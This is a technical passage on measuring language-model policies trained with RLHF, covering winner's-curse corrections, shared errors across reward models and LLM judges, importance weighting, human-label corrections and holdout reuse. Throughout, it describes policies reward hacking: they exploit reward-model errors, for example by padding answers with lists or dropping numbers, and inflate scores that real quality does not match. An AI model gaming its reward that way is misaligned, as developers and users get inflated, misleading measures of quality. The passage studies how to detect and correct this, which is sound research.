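Regret measures the harm from choosing a worse policy. The selective winner's curse always equals the global winner's curse plus the regret. Of the three, the selective winner's curse is closest to the optimism gap because it compares a policy's score with that policy's quality.

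*Valuing Winners* compares the corrections in simulated experiments, mostly with two options and 20 to 100 participants. No method was best throughout. When the options were equal or nearly so, cross-fitting removed the selective bias best, though its intervals could be too narrow in small samples. For moderate differences, the most reliable intervals came from the hybrid method and a new method based on empirical likelihood, which makes few assumptions about the shape of the data. When the difference was large, the uncorrected score did best. Bootstrap corrections, which estimate the bias by repeatedly resampling the data, depended heavily on a setting that the analyst must choose.

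Picking the checkpoint with the highest score on all the data always gave the lowest regret. If the two checkpoints truly differ by 0.05, choosing between them on all 400 prompts gives an expected regret of 0.008, while choosing on only 200 gives 0.012. A developer who cares most about the quality of the released policy should therefore select on all the prompts and either collect new data for the reported score or use a correction that doesn't change which checkpoint is selected.

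In another simulation, calibrated to an online testing platform where 82% of the options had no effect, cross-fitting again had the lowest or joint-lowest bias, but Bayesian shrinkage had the lowest overall error because its estimates varied less. Developers comparing many similar checkpoints probably also face small differences and several near-ties.

### Correcting adaptive benchmarks

Developers often try many prompts or program settings on a benchmark and report the best result. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a correction for this called SIREN. The search first has to end and leave a fixed shortlist of candidates. SIREN then takes a separate set of questions and repeatedly divides it in half. In each split $r$, candidate $k$ receives a score $S_{rk}$ on one half, which sets its weight, and a score $T_{rk}$ on the other half, which counts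 towards the result:

$$\hat\theta = \frac1R\sum_{r=1}^{R}\sum_k q_{rk}\,T_{rk}, \qquad q_{rk} = \frac{e^{S_{rk}/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{S_{rl}/\tau}}.$$

Here $\tau$ controls how strongly the weights favour the best candidates and is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. SIREN computes an interval by repeatedly giving each question a random weight and measuring how much the result varies. This calculation includes each question's effect on the candidates' weights, which an ordinary interval for the winner leaves out, and it doesn't require repeating the search.

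The guarantee applies to large sets of independent questions and a fixed shortlist. It also requires weights that change smoothly with the scores, whereas always picking the top candidate makes the weights jump near a tie. In simulations of near-ties, intervals for the top-candidate rule covered the target as little as 89.8% of the time, compared with 93.7% to 96.0% for SIREN's weights.

Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with eleven open-weight models on mathematics and law questions, using two search methods and four budgets. The highest observed score exceeded a reference value for SIREN's weighted rule by an average of 1.0 to 3.1 percentage points, depending on the subject and search method. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

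Those figures overstate the winner's curse because SIREN estimates something close to the average of the shortlist, and the best candidate should score above that average even without luck. With the paper's setting of $\tau = 1$, for example, candidates with accuracies of 35% and 25% get weights of 52.5% and 47.5%. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with the fresh-data performance of its own rule, the mean absolute errors were nearly equal, at 0.22 points for the highest score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods also gave the correct answer on whether tuning had helped in 165 of 176 cases. SIREN is therefore useful mainly for its intervals, and only for a developer who wants to know how the weighted rule performs.

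Reusing a test set can even be the cautious choice. Chen and Li (2026), in *When the Winner's Curse Protects*, consider a developer who has picked the best of several checkpoints on a set of questions, trained it further, and wants to know whether the update helped. If luck raised the old checkpoint's score on those questions, reusing them will make the update look worse than it is. Reusing the questions also saves money because the old checkpoint's answers are already scored. With 256 new evaluations, the developer can compare the checkpoints on 256 reused questions but only 128 new ones.

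Chen and Li's test counts the questions that the update fixed and those that it broke. If it fixed 15 and broke 5, fair coin flips would give a result at least this favourable 2.1% of the time, so the update passes at the 5% level. They prove that the false-positive rate stays below 5% even when the checkpoints' answers are correlated. The proof requires right-or-wrong scores, independent questions, and a training recipe fixed before anyone sees the results on those questions. In two sets of experiments planned in advance, the test led to better decisions than always or never accepting updates, but the experiments did not show an advantage over a test on new questions with the same budget.

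This protection disappears when the update optimizes the policy against the same reward model that scores the test. In the earlier two-stage example, the optimism gap was 1 after data selection and 2 after reinforcement learning. Subtracting the old policy's score removes only 1 of those 2 points, so a true gain of 1 from reinforcement learning is measured as 2.

### Trained policies and biased scores

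When choosing from a list of checkpoints, the selection event is simple, since checkpoint A is selected whenever its score is higher than the others'. In reinforcement learning, nobody can write down which reward-model errors would have led to the same final policy. Conditioning on the exact final weights would not help either. Fithian and colleagues show that the more of the data a test conditions on, the less information remains for inference, until the best available test rejects at random 5% of the time.

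Statisticians have begun to handle selection events that are hard to describe. *Flexible Selective Inference with Flow-based Transport Maps* (2025) uses flows, which transform one probability distribution into another, to do conditional inference without an explicit description of the event. This would be harder to apply to a policy, because a computer can repeat a choice between regression models thousands of times, but repeating a policy's selection event would mean retraining the reward model and the policy each time.

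An interval valid for every selection avoids this problem but would be far too wide. If a response has 200 tokens and each can be any of 100,000, there are $10^{1000}$ possible responses. If their errors were independent and normal, the largest would be about $\sqrt{2\log 10^{1000}}$, or 68 standard deviations. A reward model's errors on similar responses are correlated, so the true figure is lower, but nobody knows by how much. The normal approximation is also least reliable for extreme scores, and Fithian and colleagues warn that it can fail even in large samples when conditioning on an increasingly high threshold.

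Even for a short list of checkpoints, these methods correct only for the randomness they model, which is usually the random choice of prompts. In the earlier example of twenty checkpoints, a perfect correction for the prompts would remove 0.03 of the overstatement and leave the 0.125 due to reward-model error. The intervals for checkpoints A and B have the same limitation, because they describe average proxy reward over all prompts of that kind, which can differ from the true reward.

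Treating the reward model's training data as random too would include estimation error, but not systematic error. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* likens existing corrections for models of treatment effects to splitting the data between two models, which is enough only if the models have the right form and use no regularization (deliberately shrinking estimates to reduce noise). Reward models are unlikely to meet either requirement. The paper also found that 47% of the studies it surveyed cited the model's predictive accuracy to defend their estimates, but predictive accuracy doesn't rule out a winner's curse.

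These corrections are better suited to the end of a pipeline. If human raters compare five candidate policies with the starting policy on the same new prompts, there are few candidates, the selection rule is known, and the reward model's errors don't enter the scores. The hybrid method or the zoom correction can then give a valid interval for the winner's win rate without setting aside any ratings. But Bastani and colleagues note that correcting the evaluation doesn't improve the policy itself.

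## Errors that separate reward models share, and checks against human labels

Splitting the preference data doesn't remove mistakes that both reward models learn, and a policy that exploits such a mistake in one model will also score well with the other.

In the running example, model A picks the best of 16 responses and scores it 2.50 on average, of which 1.25 is true reward and 1.25 is error. Suppose model B is equally accurate and its errors have a correlation of $\rho$ with A's. If the errors are normal, B's expected error on any response is $\rho$ times A's error, so B's average score for the winner is

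$$1.25 + \rho \times 1.25.$$

With independent errors, this is 1.25, the correct value. With $\rho = 0.6$, it is 2.00, so scoring the winner with B removes only 40% of the overstatement. The correlation would be 0.6 if systematic error shared by both models made up 60% of each model's error variance and independent estimation error made up the rest.

A's score was 1.25 too high, but the developer sees only the scores of 2.50 and 2.00 and could easily conclude that it was 0.50 too high. A higher correlation brings the two scores closer together, so B's agreement becomes more reassuring even as B becomes less useful as a check. Adding models C, D and E doesn't help if they have the same correlation with A, because their average score for the winner is also 2.00.

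Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that no analysis of the scores alone can reveal the error that reward models share. Write model $j$'s score as $r + e_j$, where $r$ is the true reward and $e_j$ is the model's error. For any function $h$ of the response that averages zero, the scores would be the same if the true reward were $r + h$ and each model's error were $e_j - h$. For example, five reward models that wrongly add half a point for a bulleted list give the same scores as five accurate models would if lists really made answers half a point better. Disagreement between the models shows only the errors they don't share, so detecting shared errors requires outside evidence about quality.

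### Two proofs that splitting is not enough

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, a 2026 paper by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, studies this problem in decisions such as which discount to offer a customer or which city to send a refugee to. It uses the term "model-based evaluation" for estimating the benefit of such decisions from a model's predictions.

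The researchers searched ten years of the journal *Management Science* to see how common this is. A language model and then a manual review narrowed 875 search results to 55 papers that fitted a model, optimized decisions with it and reported an improvement. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation, and 35 evaluated the decisions with the same model used to choose them. Only four trained a separate evaluation model on held-out data. Nineteen defended their estimates as stable, for example across subsamples. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none accounted for the optimization.

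One proof is behind the earlier example of a model of the wrong shape. Suppose the outcome rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as the treatment $t$ increases from 0 to 0.9, then falls back to 0 at $t = 1$. An analyst has unlimited data without noise, spread evenly over $t$, and fits a line $\beta t$. Least squares gives

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t f(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \frac{(1+0.9)/6}{1/3} = 0.95.$$

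The line never turns down, so the analyst chooses $t = 1$ and predicts an outcome of 0.95. The actual outcome is 0. Yet the model's mean squared error is only about 0.03, because its large errors occur only in a small part of the range. Moving the peak to 0.99 cuts the mean squared error to 0.003 and raises the prediction to 0.995. Either half of a split would produce the same line.

A more flexible model could follow the peak, but flexible models need regularization. The other proof shows that regularization can cause the same problem even when the model has the right form. Suppose an agency sends nearly all refugees to city B and very few to city A. A person's outcome is $bx$, where $x$ describes the person and averages zero, and the city makes no difference. The model has one term for $x$ and another for $x$ in city B only. Because almost everyone is in B, the two terms are hard to tell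 apart in the data. Ridge regression, which penalizes large coefficients, therefore gives each a coefficient of about $b/2$.

The model now predicts $bx$ in city B, which is right, but only $bx/2$ in city A. For a person with $x = -1$, it predicts $-b$ in B and $-b/2$ in A, so A looks better. Moving everyone with a negative $x$ to A appears to raise the average outcome by $b/(2\sqrt{2\pi})$, or about $0.2b$, when the true gain is zero. A model trained on fresh data divides the effect in the same way, so it predicts the same false gain. Both models look accurate on the historical data because those data contain few people in city A.

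In both proofs, the bias is the evaluation model's error averaged over the options that the new policy chooses. With separate data, the random part of that error averages to zero, but the systematic part remains.

### The refugee-matching simulation

Two studies of refugee matching, from 2018 and 2021, estimated that algorithms could raise employment by 22% to 75%. To test how the studies arrived at these figures, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin simulated refugees whose chance of finding work depended on their own characteristics and on their location, but not on the combination of the two. Under these conditions, no reassignment can raise expected employment when every location is full. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign another 1,000 to 43 locations.

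The 2018 study's method, which uses gradient-boosted decision trees, produced a false gain of around 60%. Two other kinds of model produced smaller false gains. The researchers also evaluated the assignments with models trained on resampled versions of the training data. This reduced the bias for boosted trees but left it large, and it didn't help for a penalized logistic regression. It removed most of the bias for a type of random forest, though not in every version of the simulation. Resampled datasets overlap heavily with the original, so the simulation did not test evaluation on an independent half of the data, and the case against independent splits rests on the two proofs.

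Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), the team behind the 2018 study, replied in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* with estimates that used refugees' actual outcomes. The agency's past assignments were close to random, so some refugees had by chance gone where the algorithm would have sent them, and their outcomes could correct or replace the model's predictions. The model had predicted a gain of 13.2 percentage points over an employment rate of 33.7%. Three estimates that used actual outcomes gave gains of 9.6, 10.8 and 14.2 points, so the team concluded that the winner's curse had not driven the original result.

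These estimates are imprecise. The interval around 9.6 runs from −4.5 to 23.6, so it is consistent with no gain. The two papers are still compatible, because the simulation shows that model-based evaluation can report a large gain when none exists, not that it did so in 2018. Bansak and colleagues suggest that regularization may even have made their model understate the differences between locations. Regularization can thus bias an estimate in either direction, and we can't tell which from the model's own predictions.

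### What carries over to reward models

The formula for the bias applies directly to reward models, because it averages the evaluator's errors over whatever the new policy chooses, and those choices can be responses. Reward models plausibly meet the conditions of the proofs too, though this is an inference. A reward model assigns one score to each response, so it can't represent raters who want different things. Training on the comparisons only once is a form of regularization. The responses an optimized policy produces may be as rare in the preference data as refugees in city A. Liu and colleagues make a similar connection when they ask what a good fit to preference data guarantees once a policy is optimized against the reward model.

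A developer cannot use the 0.95 or the 60% to predict how far a second reward model will overrate a policy, because that depends on how much error the two reward models share on the policy's responses. But the developer can ask raters to judge any response the new policy generates, whereas the resettlement agency can never observe how a refugee would have fared in another city.

### Ensembles of reward models

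Before turning to human labels, many researchers tried combining several reward models into one reward. If the models make different mistakes, the average should be harder to exploit than any single model. For $J$ equally accurate models whose errors have variance $\sigma_e^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the error of the average score has variance

$$\sigma_e^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho\right).$$

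As $J$ grows, this approaches $\rho\,\sigma_e^2$ rather than zero. The table applies the formula to the best-of-16 example, with the winner chosen by average score.

| Reward models | Correlation of errors | Winner's score | Winner's true reward | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 2.50 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 5 | 0 | 1.93 | 1.61 | 0.32 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.29 | 1.36 | 0.93 |
| Unlimited | 0.6 | 2.23 | 1.40 | 0.84 |

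With a correlation of 0.6, five models already give most of the benefit that any number could.

In 2023 experiments by Coste and colleagues, cautious ensembles of five reward models prevented overoptimization. The five models shared a pretrained network and differed only in the starting values of the output layer and the order of the examples. With a quarter of the labels wrong, a plain average of the five still led to overoptimization in best-of-N. The results for cautious ensembles are optimistic because the only wrong labels were random flips of a gold model's labels, which don't push all five models in the same direction the way a bias common to human raters would.

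In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) used human preference labels for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, then fine-tuned each one five times per task. The 25 reward models for each task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data. But two models from different pretraining runs chose different responses as the best of 16 more than half the time, and reinforcement learning made the reward models disagree more. Agreement on a benchmark is therefore a poor guide to how independent two reward models will be on optimized responses.

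When one reward model picked the best of several responses, other reward models from the same pretraining run overrated its picks more than models from different runs did. Ensembles therefore worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. On summaries of Reddit posts, best-of-N with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble from a single pretraining run and 85.3% for single reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that the 2022 split by Bai and colleagues understated how far the policies had exploited the reward, because its two reward models shared their pretraining.

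Even the more varied ensembles shared errors. After reinforcement learning for helpfulness, about half of the policy's answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of responses in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for summary quality, and became shorter and left out numbers when it was for factual accuracy. Every member of the ensemble favoured these changes, so averaging could not prevent them. The researchers suggest that all the models extrapolate in the same wrong direction when responses are far from the training data.

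Their evaluation also shows that a second reward model can miss some overoptimization. The win rates above came from a larger reward model trained on the same preference data. The researchers then used PaLM 2, a language model that had not seen that data, to compare the responses, and found more overoptimization.

Later theory is consistent with these results. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that training against an ensemble of reward models with unbiased errors approaches the result of training on the true reward as the ensemble grows. The policy can still exploit errors that the models share.

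### Pessimistic reward models

A pessimistic reward gives a response a lower score when its quality is uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining an ensemble are special cases or approximations of a single formula,

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big],$$

where the expectation is over the scores a response might deserve, such as those from the ensemble's members. A very large $\beta$ gives the average score and a very small one gives the lowest. In between, the formula is roughly the average minus the variance divided by $2\beta$. If four reward models score a response 2 and one scores it −1, the average is 1.4, the lowest score is −1, and the formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 0.43. If all five wrongly score it 2, every version gives 2.

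*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* uses only one reward model. Its method, PET, repeatedly finds the responses that the reward model scores highest and retrains the model to score them lower, while still fitting the human comparisons. A response then keeps a high score only if the comparisons support it. The paper reports that, after PPO without a KL penalty, the policy trained on the pessimistic model beat human-written summaries 40.8% of the time, compared with 7.2% for a policy trained on the ordinary model.

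An ordinary reward model with a KL penalty reached 40.2%, so despite the apparently large improvement, pessimism replaced the KL penalty on this task without clearly improving on it. The comparison is also weaker because a language model judged the summaries. The method's theoretical guarantee assumes that the set of possible reward models includes the true reward, so it doesn't cover cases where none of them matches it.

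Other methods penalize unfamiliar responses. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the score before choosing the best of $N$ responses. Unlike a penalty for disagreement, this could catch an error that every reward model shares, if the error occurs on unusual responses. But it would also penalize unusual responses that are good. Caution at one stage also may not make the next stage safer. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) found that keeping a policy closer to its reference while training on stored data can increase reward hacking when the policy later trains on its own responses.

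### Errors shared across model families

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models make more of the same errors when they share a developer or architecture, and also when both are accurate. Choosing an evaluator from another company may therefore reduce shared errors, but the link with accuracy makes it harder to find an evaluator that is both good and independent.

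Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured this for language model judges on pairs of responses with known labels. Three leading commercial judges (GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5) were right on 91% to 93% of the pairs, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. All three erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. By the formula

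$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

which follows from the variance of an average, the three provided about as much independent information as 1.4 judges. A set of ten judges, made from five smaller open-weight models with two styles of prompt each, had a correlation of 0.21 and counted as 3.5.

Errors were about as correlated between leading models from different companies (0.42 on average) as between three Gemini models (0.40 on average). Pairs of a leading model and an open-weight one had a correlation of only 0.07. On a dataset of safety judgements, a majority vote among the three commercial judges was right 68% of the time, below the judges' individual average of 71%.

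Ignoring the shared errors can change a conclusion. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 pairs from one category of the benchmark. A test that treated the ten judges' 1,000 votes as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the draws, compared with 52% for a test that treated each pair as one observation.

These correlations describe right-or-wrong verdicts on benchmark pairs, so a developer can't put them straight into the formula for reward scores. Some of the apparent errors may also be mistakes in the labels, since every judge that answers a mislabeled pair correctly seems to make the same error. Flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed the correlation among the open-weight judges, but label errors could matter more for judges that miss only 8% of pairs. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found correlated errors even between language models and a different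 kind of automated grader, but could not determine whether the cause was shared training, overly literal reading, unstated conventions or disagreement among raters.

Using a gold reward model to measure shared error has a similar weakness. Suppose two reward models and the gold model all have independent errors with a variance of 1. If the developer treats the gold score as the truth and subtracts it from each reward model's score, both measured errors include the gold model's error and have a correlation of 0.5. Afrin and Shihab show that two outside measures can remove this effect if their errors are independent of each other and of the reward models' errors. They recommend measures that work by different mechanisms, such as an exact program check and a held-out judge.

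### Importance weighting and the doubly robust formula

Suppose raters have already judged $n$ responses from the starting policy. Let $Y_i$ be 1 if they preferred response $i$ to a fixed reference answer, and 0 otherwise. Importance weighting reuses these judgements to estimate how often a new policy $\pi$ would win:

$$\hat V_{\text{IW}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i Y_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(y_i \mid x_i)}.$$

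The weight is the same factor $w$ as in the earlier covariance formula. If a response made up 10% of the starting policy's answers to a prompt and makes up 30% of the new policy's, the human judgement of that response counts three times. The formula doesn't use a reward model, so the estimate contains no reward-model error. It requires that the starting policy could have written anything the new policy writes, and that the developer did not use these judgements to train the new policy.

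The doubly robust formula adds a reward model to reduce noise:

$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[\bar r(x_i) + w_i\big(Y_i - \hat r(x_i,y_i)\big)\Big].$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward model's predicted chance of winning, and $\bar r(x_i)$ is its average prediction for the new policy's responses to prompt $x_i$. The weighted term uses the human judgements to estimate the error in these predictions and correct for it. The estimate is called doubly robust because it is accurate in large samples if either the weights or the predictions are right. If the weights are known and the reward model was trained on other data, even a very inaccurate reward model adds noise but no bias.

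The weights vary more as responses get longer, which makes the same number of judgements less informative. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the weight for a response is a product of one ratio per token. Suppose that on the starting policy's responses each ratio is independently 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability. The average squared weight for $T$ tokens is then $1.01^T$. Dividing the number of judgements by this average gives the number of equally weighted judgements that would be as informative.

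| Tokens per response | KL from starting policy | Average squared weight | Effective number out of 10,000 judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 7.3 | about 1,400 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | about 21,000 | fewer than 1 |

At 1,000 tokens, a few responses with enormous weights determine the estimate, and most of the human judgements have almost no effect on it. A change of 10% per token is small, and reinforcement learning can easily produce a larger one. Bastani and colleagues describe the same loss of precision in treatment decisions. They propose choosing a policy partly by how confidently the data can confirm that it is an improvement, which favours policies close to the old one. The loss is smaller for best-of-16, because its weights can't exceed 16 however long the response is. In that case, 10,000 judgements give about as much precision as 1,200 unweighted ones.

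The doubly robust formula also normally needs separate data for training the reward model. Training on an outcome moves the model's prediction towards it, so the model's errors look smaller than they are. Jain, Braun and Imaizumi (2026), in *High-Dimensional Off-Policy Evaluation Without Sample Splitting Using an Onsager Correction*, give an example with two actions and a reward that is always 1. With twice as many observations as input dimensions and a single training step of size 0.5, the estimate approaches 0.75 instead of the correct value of 1 as the observations and dimensions grow together.

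A November 2026 method estimates how much each observation influenced its own prediction and removes that influence. With this adjustment, known as an Onsager correction, the same data can be used to train the model, choose when to stop training, and evaluate a policy. In the largest simulation in one set, the method reduced the bias from 0.0149 to 0.0006. Its estimates were about as accurate as those from ten-fold cross-fitting and took much less computing time.

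The guarantee requires normally distributed inputs, past actions chosen with known probabilities that don't depend on the input, and a policy fixed independently of the data. A policy trained against a reward model that learned from the same data violates the last condition. The method still uses importance weights, so it doesn't solve the problem with long texts.

### Correcting scores with human labels on new outputs

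The weights are unnecessary if raters judge the new policy's own responses, and raters don't have to judge all of them. In prediction-powered inference, a model scores a large set of outputs, and people label a random sample of the same kind of output. The average difference between the human labels and the model's scores on that sample is then used to correct the model's average score on the large set.

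Suppose the new and starting policies each answer 10,000 prompts, and the reward model gives the new policy a win rate of 70%. Raters then compare the two policies' answers to another 400 randomly chosen prompts. On those, the reward model again gives 70%, but the raters give 61%. The reward model is 9 points too high, so the corrected estimate is $70 - 9 = 61\%$. If the reward model had given 72% on the 400 prompts because they happened to suit the new policy, and the raters had still given 61%, the estimate would be $70 - 11 = 59\%$.

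*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) writes the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \hat p - \frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m(\hat Y_j - Y_j),$$

where $\hat p$ is the model's win rate on the large set, and $\hat Y_j$ and $Y_j$ are the model's and the rater's verdicts on labelled pair $j$. This is the doubly robust formula with every weight equal to 1. The estimate is unbiased whatever errors the reward model makes, including errors that it shares with every other reward model.

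Its precision depends on how often the model and the raters disagree. If $p$ and $\theta$ are the true win rates according to the model and the raters, and $d$ is the rate of disagreement, the variance is

$$\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{d-(\theta-p)^2}{m}.$$

The table shows the 95% margins of error in the example, with $n = 10{,}000$ and $m = 400$. For the last column, the developer multiplies the model's contribution by whatever fraction gives the smallest margin.

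| Disagreement | 400 human labels alone | Full correction | Partial correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | ±4.8 points | ±3.8 points | ±3.5 points |
| 25% | ±4.8 points | ±4.9 points | ±4.3 points |
| 32% | ±4.8 points | ±5.5 points | ±4.6 points |

When the reward model disagrees with human labels 25% of the time, which is not unusual, the full correction is slightly less precise than the 400 labels alone. In an experiment in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, agreed with human preferences 68.34% of the time, which corresponds to the last row. The paper therefore trains a classifier to predict where the judge and a human will agree, and uses it to filter the judge's verdicts. For a single win rate, though, most of the information comes from the human labels, and a developer who can collect 400 could report their average.

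The 9-point correction also applies only to the policy whose answers the raters judged. After another thousand updates, the policy may exploit the reward model more, and the developer would need new labels to find out. The labels also must not have influenced training or the choice of policy, or the winner's curse would affect the human figures too.

### What human labels can miss

Human raters typically agree with one another 60% to 75% of the time, according to Coste and colleagues. Their random mistakes pull a measured win rate towards 50%. If raters choose the wrong answer in 15% of comparisons, two of them will agree about 75% of the time, and a measured win rate of 61% corresponds to a true rate of about 66%. The raters would then understate the improvement, and part of the 9-point correction would come from their errors rather than the reward model's.

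More labels make the result more precise but don't remove this effect or any bias the raters share. If the raters prefer confident answers, and so did the people whose comparisons trained the reward model, some of the false improvement will also appear in the human labels, and the corrected win rate of 61% will still be too high. A developer who hires the same kind of raters and gives them the same instructions can expect many of the same mistakes. Raters with more time, relevant expertise or access to sources can catch some of these errors, and for tasks with checkable answers a program can test part of each response.

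## Reuse over repeated rounds of training

Developers usually train many versions of a policy, using the scores of one version to decide what to change in the next. A test set or held-out reward model therefore loses some of its independence each time its scores influence a decision.

Suppose a developer trains a policy against reward model A. In each round, the developer makes four variants of the current policy and keeps the one that an independent reward model, B, scores highest. The variants' true average rewards have a standard deviation of 0.10, and so do B's average errors on them. By the earlier best-of-N formula, one round raises true reward and B's error by 0.073 each. If each round starts from the last winner and adds new, independent variation, ten rounds raise both by 0.73, so the improvement measured by B is twice the real one. Choosing once among 40 variants of the original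 policy would take the same number of scores but raise true reward and B's error by only 0.15 each.

Similarly, within a single run of reinforcement learning, each policy update changes the responses collected next, so errors in the feedback can affect later learning (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models*).

### The reusable holdout

Machine-learning competitions have the same problem. Hardt (2015) explains in *The reusable holdout* that teams repeatedly submit models and see their scores on a fixed set of hidden data. Once a team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends on the hidden data, and its score can keep rising while its real accuracy does not. Most earlier corrections, including SIREN, don't cover this case because they assume the list of candidates is fixed in advance.

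*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows how large the effect can be. The researchers generated 20,000 examples, each with 10,000 random features and a random label, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. They split the examples evenly into a training set and a holdout set. They then kept features that correlated with the label in the same direction in both sets, by at least one standard deviation, and combined up to 500 of them into a classifier. The classifier was right on more than 63% of the holdout examples.

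A short calculation reproduces this figure. About 5% of the features, or roughly 500, pass both checks by chance. Their correlation with the label in the holdout set averages about 0.015, so one such feature would be only 50.6% accurate on its own. The classifier combines the small amount of information about the holdout set that each check provides. When it adds up 500 features, the signal grows in proportion to the number of features while the noise grows only with its square root, which brings the accuracy to about 63%.

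Dwork and colleagues' remedy is an algorithm called Thresholdout, which controls access to the holdout set. When a developer asks for an average, such as a classifier's accuracy, Thresholdout calculates it on both the training and holdout sets. If the two differ by less than a threshold with random noise added, it returns the training average. Otherwise, it returns the holdout average plus random noise and deducts one from a fixed budget. It stops answering when the budget runs out.

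With a threshold of 4 points, Thresholdout would usually return 70% for a classifier that is right on 70% of the training set and 69% of the holdout set. The developer would learn only that the two figures are close. For a classifier with 80% and 69%, it would return about 69% and use one unit of budget. The noise limits how much any one holdout example can affect the answers, a property called differential privacy. This limit still holds when later questions depend on earlier answers. In the random-label experiment, Thresholdout prevented almost all the overfitting to the holdout set.

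The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but the number that reveal overfitting can grow only with roughly the square of that size, a limit that *The Generic Holdout* (2018) also notes. The proof's formula requires about 55 million holdout examples to keep 100 answers within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence and fewer than ten cases of overfitting. Dwork and colleagues don't intend the proof's values for direct use, and they used much less noise in their experiment than the proof requires.

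If the holdout set consists of prompts, Thresholdout protects the average score over prompts but does not correct the reward model's errors. A reward model trained on held-out comparisons is harder to protect, because its scores are not simple averages over those comparisons. Dwork and colleagues propose SparseValidate for such cases. It answers any yes-or-no question about the holdout data but stops after a set number of "yes" answers.

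A developer could use this method to raise an alarm when a new policy's score from the held-out reward model is too far below its score from the training reward model. Without a limit on alarms, twenty yes-or-no checks can produce about a million sequences of answers, each of which might lead the developer to a different policy. If the method stops after two alarms, only 211 sequences are possible, so the policies have much less opportunity to adapt to the held-out model's errors. But an error that both reward models share would not set off an alarm.

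### Loops that keep whatever scores better

Hu and Tang measured how quickly a reused evaluation set becomes misleading. In their experiments, a language model follows a written instruction to solve a task. The tasks were sorting questions by type, sorting messages from bank customers and solving school mathematics problems. In each of 20 generations, the model receives the current instruction and four of its failures, then writes four new versions. The loop scores these on the same small set of items each time and adopts the best one if it beats the current instruction, a rule called greedy acceptance.

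For their main study, Hu and Tang wrote down their hypotheses in advance and ran each of four model-task combinations eight times. They measured real accuracy on 600 held-out items. The table shows the current instruction's selection score minus its held-out accuracy, in percentage points, after subtracting the same difference for the starting instruction.

| Items used for selection | Generations 1–3 | Generations 4–10 | Generations 11–20 |
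|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 13.6 |
| 64 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| 256 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Without that subtraction, the final selection score exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points with 16 items and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On the bank messages, loops with 16 items raised the selection score by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6. Larger selection sets also produced better instructions for sorting questions, raising the smaller model's real gain from 13.7 points with 16 items to 24.2 with 256, but they made no clear difference in mathematics.

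The overstatement grew more slowly in later generations, perhaps because of what Hu and Tang call lock-in. Suppose the current instruction is really 60% accurate but got 12 of the 16 items right, a score of 75%. A new version that is really 65% accurate will usually score less than 75% and be rejected, unless it benefits from the same luck. It is unclear whether lock-in blocks real improvements, because most of the possible improvements that the loops rejected in late generations were too small to distinguish from zero. A policy that is trained further probably keeps more of its earlier behavior than a rewritten instruction does, so its errors may keep building up as in the ten-round example.

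More careful acceptance rules did not help over whole runs. One rule chose a version using half of the items and adopted it only if it also won on the other half. With 16 items, its final accuracy was 1.6 points lower than with greedy acceptance. A Bayesian rule that used results from a pilot study ended 2.1 points lower. Neither difference was statistically significant. Requiring a significant improvement before each change lowered accuracy on question sorting by 7.4 and 12.3 points with the two models, because real improvements are rarely statistically significant on 16 items.

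Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 items that the loop had never used measured progress more accurately than the loop's own report. This took 128 evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop uses for selection. Across 151 runs with 16 items, the loop's report overstated the gain by an average of 10.8 points. The check removed this bias on average and reduced the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. But the average real gain was only 6.2 points, so a single check often couldn't show whether a loop had improved the instructions at all. Measuring gains of a few points would take several hundred items.

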